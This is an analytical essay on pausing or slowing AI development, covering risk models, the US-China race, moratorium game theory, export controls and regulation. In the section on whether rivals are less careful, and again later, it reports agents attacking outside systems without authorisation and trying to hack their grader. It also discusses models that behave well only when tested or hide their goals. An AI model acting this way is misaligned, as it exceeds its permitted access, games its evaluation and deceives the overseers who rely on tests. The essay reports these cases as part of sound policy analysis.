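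One possible example of overhang is the American navy. A LessWrong commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* notes that treaties limited warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. During the Second World War, the United States expanded its aircraft carrier fleet about eightfold in four years. The study's author replied that the available fleet-size figures were unreliable and showed nothing similar for most other great powers. In any case, a country at war with Japan would have built many carriers even without the earlier treaties.

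Gan's result is more useful than these analogies because it shows what the dispute depends on. In the model, step hazard depends only on how far the technology moves, so hurrying after a pause reduces the time spent with dangerous models without adding step hazard. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, as people who fear an overhang expect.

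Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent ζ, which sets how steeply step hazard rises with speed, allows a rough estimate of how a pause changes the risk. In the early twelve-month pause described above, safety research achieves nothing, and the company moves twice as fast as it otherwise would have when it resumes and 35% faster at the end. If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, the risk falls from 75% to about 70%. If ζ is 2, hurrying adds about 0.29 to the step hazard but saves only 0.201 of state hazard, so the risk rises to about 78%. The pause makes no difference to the risk if ζ is about 1.6, but nobody has measured ζ for AI.

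Hurrying after a pause also loses some of the pause's benefit if safety research does work. The 40% risk in the earlier example assumes that the company returns to its old pace after the pause. If it uses its extra chips to catch up, safety researchers gain only 5.2 months overall instead of twelve, and the same formulas give a risk of about 52%. That is still much lower than 75%, but about a third of the benefit is lost. An agreement that limits the speed of development after a pause could prevent this loss.

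The risk of a sudden jump in AI progress is greatest after long pauses. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement to pause AI could leave so much computing power unused that AI would advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It has proposed that countries arrange to destroy each other's computing power in that event.

### Can researchers learn without new models?

A pause might also make safety research less productive, as Nora Belrose argued in an online debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking companies to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. According to Alexander, the debate's organisers could not find anybody to defend that proposal as it stood. Most participants thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare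 their next big models anyway.

Belrose argued that developers make a system safe by building it, watching how it misbehaves and correcting it. A pause would break this cycle by leaving researchers with GPT-4 and weaker models, which they could already control fairly well. As evidence, Belrose cited the period before large language models, when researchers had nothing resembling general AI to experiment on. Belrose thought their theories were worse than useless because they led the field into dead ends that still confused people.

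Other participants challenged both parts of this. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the books in question, had got some things right and had described something like the direction that research later took. Several people doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour showed much, since an AI system could say nice things to the people who control it while secretly pursuing other goals. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, and he called for broader surveys. So few responses cannot settle the matter, but his question was the right one, because Belrose's argument depends on how soon researchers run out of things to learn from a model.

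By 2026, part of the argument against pausing was being used to support slowing down. Amodei's case for a slowdown relies on Belrose's premise that stronger models make better research subjects. If they do, a pause is more valuable once those models exist. Alexander had already described a similar "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous. But aiming for the last possible moment would be risky. By Gan's numbers, a pause planned for month 15 would lower the risk if it began on time, but raise it if officials took two months to agree that the moment had come.

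Gan assumes that researchers can learn from the same model for twelve months without slowing down, which Belrose would dispute. This matters little for an early pause, which lowers risk at almost any learning rate. But a pause at month 15 lowers risk only if the learning rate exceeds 0.049, and half the assumed rate of 0.086 would be too low. Belrose's argument is therefore much stronger against a late pause than an early one, unless catching up afterwards is itself dangerous.

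### What would show how productive safety research is?

The sizes of the effects in Gan's model depend on forecasters' judgments and on illustrative assumptions, such as the equal split between state and step hazard. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range for the risk and also tries 25%. The same proportional cut would then take the risk from 25% to about 10%. The date at which pausing stops helping would not move, because *A* and *w* shrink together. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18, and safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 1.7 points instead of 5.4, and the restriction to older models raises it by 14.5 instead of 16.8.

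The condition *mA* > *w* applies whatever values the three quantities take, as long as development after the pause follows the course it would have taken anyway. But to use it to decide whether to pause, a government needs some estimate of all three, and *m* is the one that research could most readily improve.

A regulator only needs to know that *m* is not too low. Suppose a government wants to promise that the industry's hazard will stay below about 5% a month and that AI will arrive no more than a year late. Gan shows that no policy can guarantee both unless the government knows that safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If it knows the figure is at least 69%, one policy that works is for the company to spend a year on nothing but safety research, then develop AI at the original pace and give all its spare computing power to safety. Under this policy, the risk of catastrophe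 is still 8% if the figure is exactly 69%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

Experiments could help estimate *m*. Researchers could train a model to have known faults, such as a hidden goal, and each month have other teams try to detect and remove the faults from that same original model using the best methods then available. If *m* is 0.086, a year of progress should cut the rate of dangerous behaviour by about 64%. If *m* is half that, the cut should be about 40%. Trying the same methods on a stronger model would show how much of the knowledge carries over. If a team that studied one model for a year found less and less, that would support Belrose. Giving some teams several times more computing power than others would show how much a pause gains by moving chips into safety research.

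These experiments would measure misbehaviour in tests, which is only a proxy for the hazard of catastrophe. A method might remove nine tenths of the faults researchers planted but miss the kind that could cause a catastrophe. A model that recognised the tests might also behave well only during them, which would make *m* look higher than it is. Late in development, that error could persuade a company to pause at a point when its model is too dangerous to keep running.

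## What happens if rivals do not slow down?

The company in Gan's model has no competitors, so it can wait as long as it likes. Real companies and countries do have competitors, and the most common objection to a slowdown is that careless developers will take the lead if careful ones slow down. In American politics, the rival cast as careless is usually China, but a company that paused alone would also worry about domestic competitors.

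The argument has four premises. Rivals are close behind the leader. They will keep going if the leader slows down, so they will overtake it and build the most dangerous systems first. They are less careful than the leader, which makes a catastrophe more likely. And it matters who leads, because whoever builds advanced AI first will gain great power over everyone else.

Even if all four are true, a slowdown does not always backfire. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the leader finishes first and 50% if the rival does, and that at full speed the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then 32%. A pause cuts the leader's own risk to 20% but raises the rival's chance of finishing first to *q*. The overall risk in percent becomes

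20(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 20 + 30*q*,

which is below 32 as long as *q* is less than 40%. If the rival is so reckless that its risk is 80%, *q* must stay below 25%. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader at full speed, the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe unless it makes the rival certain to win.

### How large is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI models on an index of their capabilities. From 2023 to early 2026, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

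The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and noted Moonshot's claim that it matched the best models available from American companies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline but added that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger systems.

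American and British government institutes then tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so American models still led in at least this field.

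The United States' lead over China in AI may have shrunk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and reports that it has roughly held since. Open-weight and closed models don't correspond exactly to Chinese and American ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It came out in October and performed about as well on three new tests as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June.

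Other reports seem to conflict on how far Chinese models trail American ones. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap in October was around 3%, the lowest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, since a 3% gap represents six months of progress if the best scores on a test rise by half a percent a month.

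The first premise is sound, since most of these estimates put China four to nine months behind. But they describe the gap while American companies are going at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be afterwards. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A slowdown in American AI would also slow much of the Chinese progress that depends on it.

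### Would China keep going?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for an AI slowdown that would eventually include China, but he also described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger". He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

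China's government responded two days later. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry, responding to an American accusation that Chinese developers were distilling American models on a large scale, said the practice was common and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

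These replies objected to containing China. Guo neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI security risks set up faster. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question about the American proposal was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

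China would probably keep going if the United States paused alone. How it would respond to an offer for both countries to slow down is much less certain, because nobody has made one without the containment measures. President Trump and Beijing each doubt that the other would slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In the same article, the security specialist John Strand says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

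### Are rivals less careful, and does it matter who leads?

People often take the third premise for granted. One real concern is that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. As AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

But American companies have not been careful enough to justify a simple comparison between a careful country and a careless one. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. Similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The comparison also leaves out differences between companies within each country, and a slowdown may change how careful the leader is.

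Trump stated the fourth premise most plainly when he said "whoever wins AI, wins". In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues more fully that democracies should lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that does not make it wrong. Someone could reasonably fear permanent rule by an AI-equipped dictatorship as much as a loss of control to AI.

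In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead decides much. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The more power advanced AI gives to whoever builds it first, the worse it would be if they lost control of it.

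### How long could a leader wait?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a worldwide halt, estimates that the United States might be able to pause for about six months before a rival caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that a leading country could pause for longer than its lead, because the follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader.

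In Gan's model, the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is

*a* + δ*G*.

When the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. The follower slows down until, near the end, it has only its own research to rely on. If *L* is the lead in months and *c* is the share of the follower's progress that came from copying when the leader stopped, the time to catch up is

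*T* = *L* × ln(1/(1 − *c*))/*c*.

This simple version assumes that the follower's own research continues at a constant speed. The table shows its results for the smallest, average and largest leads that Epoch AI found.

| Lead when the leader stops | No copying | Half from copying | Four fifths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
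| 14 months | 14 months | 19.4 months | 28.2 months |

Nobody has measured *c* for China. Gan takes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculates how much copying would make both true. In the full model, where the follower's research accelerates, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If most Chinese progress is homegrown, the extra time largely disappears.

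Gan then adds this follower to the eighteen-month model of a single company and lets it race at full speed. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the middle column, the first country to finish the period ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

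| What the leader does | First to finish ends the danger | Both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start, freed computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows throughout, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends more on safety, without slowing | 57% | 99% |
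| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

If the danger ends once either side finishes, the early pause with safety research cuts the risk by almost two thirds, even though the rival never slows down. A less careful rival does not make the leader's own systems safer, and those systems account for 67 points of the 80% risk in a full-speed race. The follower accounts for only 13, because the leader reaches the dangerous levels first.

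However, the follower draws level by the end of the twelve-month pause, so a government that waited that long and had overestimated *c* would already have lost the lead.

Capping the monthly risk and using only older models for research both raise the total risk in the middle column. With no rival, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68%. But both measures slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to reach equally dangerous levels. The follower's share of the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and 36 under the restriction. A regulator who tested either measure on American companies alone would wrongly conclude that it reduces the risk.

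If both countries must finish, a pause by one achieves little. The leader's year of safety research then helps mostly if the follower can use it. If the follower adopts half of what the leader's researchers learn, the risk after the early pause falls from 94% to 47%.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. To stay ahead indefinitely, it must progress at least as fast as the follower's own research. In this calibration, that takes only about 0.9% of the leader's computing power, instead of the usual 50%. But at that pace its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and it would have no time to respond if the follower sped up.

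### Why an agreement runs out of time

If both countries pause for twelve months, the risk falls to 27%, barely below the 29% from the leader's pause alone. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. After 24 months the risk is 7%, and after 36 months it is 2.3%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger and nobody cheats.

Cheating gets easier as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed development on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Someone comparing the two countries' models over those two years of pause would see no change, but the leader would have about half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

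Gan uses a game to work out when this breaks an agreement. Each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts development and both are back in a race. With a probability *p* of being caught, a cheat can expect

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*.

Cheating is no better than complying once *p*, the chance of being caught, reaches 32%. Inspectors with twelve months to catch a cheat need much less effort to reach 32% than inspectors with six. In Gan's example, enough monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start and by 1.80 after two years. Before subtracting monitoring, the payoff from cooperation is only 1.5 higher than from racing, so both countries would rather race after month 18.9, when the reduction passes 1.5.

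The payoffs and costs are invented, and how long the agreement can last depends heavily on them. It can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot begin if monitoring costs twice as much. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and could not be deterred at the original cost.

Deterrence is also a weak standard for monitoring, because a country that cheats despite a 32% chance of detection still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring from the start, which would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth. A government that doubts its rival's rationality would have good reason to reject such an agreement.

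The game's risks are lower than those in the rest of the model. Greater risk gives countries more reason to agree but makes it harder to punish whoever breaks the agreement. If a race carries an 80% risk, a leader that catches a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart development is not credible. Safety research eventually makes a race safe enough for the threat to work, and an agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is worth less, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement lasts only a few days.

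All of this assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. In the calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Overtaking the leader therefore matters only if a country could do something decisive while ahead.

### When would a country choose to stop?

The argument from rivals usually rests on the assumption that racing is each country's best choice, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simpler game to examine when this holds for a race to superintelligence. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

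In the model, two countries each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose *C* if there is a catastrophe. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

If two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. When uncertainty about the technology is low, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

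Pausing while the other country races is much harder to justify. The table gives the lowest *C* at which pausing is better, calculated from the paper's formulas for evenly matched countries.

| Conditions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

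In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do, so a moratorium and a race are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. Unlike in the usual picture of a race, neither country wants to cheat on a moratorium once it is confident the other will comply.

A large lead gives a country more time to catch cheating, but it also makes a moratorium harder in this game because the country behind has more reason to cheat. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both pause, the country behind can raise its own chance from 20% to 53% by racing, and will pause only if *C* is above 3.1. With some combinations of lead and cost, the leader pauses and the country behind races anyway. Gan finds a similar effect when the leader would gain 60% of the control in a race instead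 of half. The follower then has less to gain from cooperating, and the last workable date for the agreement falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

These thresholds look easy to meet, since most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as geopolitical supremacy is good. But in the game, two countries that both "pause" still produce a safe winner, so nobody gives up the benefits of superintelligence or waits decades for them. A real moratorium would mean losing or delaying those benefits, so *C* would have to be higher to justify it. The game also leaves out verification and assumes that the race ends when one country wins.

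A country's decision depends on the cost and risk its leaders perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing public letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Trump's response in September 2026 is evidence against their claim, at least for the government whose choice matters most. His response does not refute the conclusion that a moratorium could serve a country's own interest, but that conclusion does not show that either government sees its interest that way.

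### Chip export controls

The United States has already tried to slow China's AI development by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with support from both parties. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. By September 2026, the debate had moved on to smuggling and to Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

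Chinese developers have less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But this gap does not show what US chip controls achieved, because the two companies also have much less money. Figures collected by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* put their annualised revenue at $2.6 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, 25 times as much. They might have bought few chips even without the controls. However, a company without enough chips cannot serve many customers, so the controls may be partly why their revenue is low.

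Some chips get through anyway. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, as AI servers typically do, so the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to roughly 21,000 to 40,000 servers. As Stewart says, this pattern fits known smuggling cases but does not prove that anyone diverted the chips.

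The controls' effect on Chinese models is even harder to isolate. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones throughout, but the gap in cyberattack capability has narrowed while the controls were in force. The first fact fits the claim that the controls slowed China down and the second fits the claim that they failed, but neither shows how large the gap would have been without them.

People who say the controls slowed China down assume that Chinese companies could and would otherwise have bought many more American chips, and that more computing power would have produced better models. Others say the controls sped China up by forcing its companies to use chips more efficiently and by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This assumes that China would have been content to keep depending on American chips. Lee observes that each country wants to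 prevent the other from controlling a technological chokepoint, which suggests that Beijing would have invested heavily in its own chips anyway, although its chipmakers might have had fewer willing customers.

Both claims could be true at different times. Suppose, with invented figures, that controls leave China with 30% less computing power today but make its supply grow by 50% a year instead of 30%. China would have less computing power than without the controls for the first two and a half years, and more after that. The controls would have slowed China when it mattered if the most dangerous period of AI development came within two years, but helped it catch up if that period came in five.

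In Gan's model, such controls give a leader more time to pause. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and the longer pause this allows lowers the risk from 29% to 24%. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the risk to 18%. These gains depend on the leader using the extra time to pause. If the leader races ahead instead, export controls may widen its lead without making its systems any safer, and may also make China less willing to join an agreement later.

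## Can a slowdown come too early, be badly designed or never end?

Even a country with no rivals could slow AI down and end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just the campaign for one, could do harm, and considers them "many and quite plausible". They include compute overhang and AI development moving to less careful countries. Most of the others are political. People may stop listening to warnings, lawmakers may write bad rules, armies may take over the research, or a temporary ban may become permanent. Bostrom describes how each could happen but gives no probabilities and hardly any examples. Some of these failures have happened with other technologies, and events since 2023 partly test others.

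### Warnings that come too early

If a pause begins before AI is very dangerous, it may appear to achieve nothing. Bostrom worries that people would then think pausing is pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A call for a pause that everyone ignores could have a similar effect, because if no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one look foolish and others take their next warning less seriously.

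A public that reasoned carefully would lose little trust in those who gave the warning, since the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence here too. If one group of experts sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years and another sees no danger, three years without a catastrophe should lower an undecided person's confidence in the first group only from 50% to 47%. But many people judge a warning by whether the disaster happened, and campaigners who exaggerate the danger deserve to lose more trust than this.

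The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, is the best test so far. It came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a new AI company the same year. According to Astral Codex Ten, even people who feared AI could not agree in the online debate later that year on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. The six months passed without a catastrophe, which could have caused the loss of credibility that Bostrom describes.

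Yet the heads of rival companies responded much more favorably to the next prominent call, Amodei's in September 2026. AI had become far more powerful by then, which probably changed more minds than the letter did. The response might have been even more favorable without the letter, but one ignored warning clearly did not ruin the next. Bostrom suggests that a failed call might also do some good by bringing more money for safety research, as a milder alternative to a pause.

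Campaigners who wait for the right moment take a political risk too. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause will be harder to get once AI reaches human level than it is now. If an early pause could damage credibility, how much that matters also depends on when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom expects the greatest benefit at a late stage, when developers can build human-level AI but have not deployed it widely. On that view, using up the public's patience early would be a serious mistake. In Gan's model, early pauses usually lower the risk most, so there is less reason to save that patience for later.

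### Rules that make AI less safe

Governments usually slow an industry through rules, and a rule can delay companies without protecting anybody. Bostrom calls this "safety theater". The paperwork delays useful products and takes up time that engineers could have spent on real dangers. A badly placed rule can even reduce how much safety work companies do.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how weak regulation can backfire. The game has two companies that share revenue. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as health care, and can improve both further. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the generalist's model, the specialist's product, or both.

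Regulating the finished product, which is what reaches the public, can lead the generalist to cut its own safety work. The generalist moves first and knows that the specialist will have to meet the legal minimum anyway, so it can leave the specialist to make up the difference.

This is clearer in a simplified version that uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Customers pay more for safer products, so each point of safety in the finished product earns each company 10. Adding *s* points of safety costs a company *s*². Without regulation, each company adds 5 points, since any further point would cost it more than 10. The product then has a safety level of 10, so each company earns 100, spends 25 and makes a profit of 75.

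Now the regulator requires a safety level of 8 in the finished product, below its current level of 10. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to add all 8 points. The generalist's profit then rises from 75 to 80, and the product's safety falls to 8.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
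| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 8 for the finished product | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 12 for the finished product | 1.05 | 10.95 | 12 | 119 | 0 |
| 6 for the general model | 6 | 5 | 11 | 74 | 85 |
| 6 for the general model and 12 for the finished product | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

In this example, a minimum for the finished product backfires if it is between 7.5 and 10. Below 7.5 it changes nothing, and above 10 it increases safety, although at 12 it leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that such backfiring is possible whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and unregulated companies would invest in both performance and safety. A rule for the generalist alone never backfires in their model.

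The remedy is to set high enough minimums for both companies. In the last row of the table, safety rises and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each was willing to do more safety work if it could be sure the other would not respond by doing less, and the two minimums provide that assurance.

The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, which is doubtful for catastrophic risks. A specialist that makes hospital software cannot easily correct a general-purpose AI that resists human control, and such an AI could do damage inside the generalist's own computer systems before any specialist received it. Both problems make rules that apply only to specialists look even worse than they do in the model.

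The best rule also depends on how long the race between developers will last. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers can skip safety precautions to move faster, at the risk of a setback. If a developer could dominate the field soon, those who skip precautions tend to win at society's expense, so regulation can help, but only at some levels of risk. If dominance is a long way off, society sometimes benefits from more risk-taking, and enforcing precautions does harm. A regulator who misjudges the timescale could therefore choose the wrong policy even if they understand everything else. But the setbacks in this model are lost benefits that the world survives, so its case for risk-taking does not extend to dangers such as extinction.

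### If AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify drastic measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and remain under human control. They expect an AI system that badly misinterprets its instructions to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

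If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, drastic measures have little risk of catastrophe to remove, so whether they help or harm depends on their side effects. Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Such policies would leave only a few models on the market, so a flaw in one could expose thousands of products at once. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to study the best models. Governments might also neglect other defences, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, and be unprepared if somebody leaked a model.

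Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the policy they prefer could also make things worse. They would rather make powerful AI widely available, so that defenders have it too, but this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also doubt that a compromise would work, because some measures that protect against one danger increase the other.

The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and expects a profound jump in its capabilities. Recent events also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI had evidently trusted its agents with enough access to attack outside computer systems. Developers therefore do not always discover bad behaviour while the stakes are low. But reliance on a few models is a real drawback of nonproliferation even if AI is extremely dangerous. The lower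 the baseline risk, the more likely this drawback is to outweigh the benefit.

### The data-centre bill

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, which house the chips that companies use to train and run AI. It would also restrict chip exports so that the computing power could not move abroad. Leicht (2026) argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause of this kind.

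Leicht's main reason is the coalition behind a pause. Some supporters fear extinction, but many more are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These groups have more voters and lobbyists, so they would win most of the arguments over details. The final law might strictly limit products but not the models that companies develop internally. Leicht thinks a pause can improve safety only with an enforceable international treaty, which would take years to negotiate. Politicians facing an election would probably pass the popular domestic part and put off the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would eventually move to countries that had not paused.

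Leicht also doubts that the bill makes milder measures more likely to pass. A radical proposal can make a moderate one look reasonable, but only if some moderates want a gentler version of the same thing. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sympathised with the sponsors' concerns, but moderate Democrats such as Senators Warner and Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht fears that condemning a pause will become an easy way for politicians to show that they support technology.

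In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) similarly worries that clumsy attempts at restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still thinks it is important to build the ability to slow AI down. Bostrom describes a severe version of the backlash, in which AI companies and officials unite to play down the risks and safety researchers lose money and influence.

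Leicht is persuasive about what a law would probably contain but less persuasive about the lack of moderate allies. Amodei's September proposal was a gentler version of what the pause campaigners wanted, though it came from the head of an AI company rather than a senator, and Trump rejected it.

A ban on building data centres has one advantage over a ban on training large models, because fewer unused chips accumulate in the country that pauses and there is less compute overhang when the ban ends. But researchers would keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had. As Carlsmith points out, better algorithms let people do more with any computing power that escapes a restriction, so the ban would become less effective over time.

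### Military projects and lasting controls

A law that paused AI might exempt national security. Bostrom warns that research would then move from companies to the military, where it might be more secret and more focused on weapons. The people doing it might be worse at alignment, and their AI systems could help somebody carry out a coup. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could increase military competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

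One precedent, which Bostrom doesn't mention, is the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. An AI agreement could work better for as long as training the best models requires huge data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

The controls that enforce a pause could also outlast the need for them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such controls would tend to grow. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from the public would have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would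 face similar demands with the next powerful digital technology, and exceptional powers would gradually become normal.

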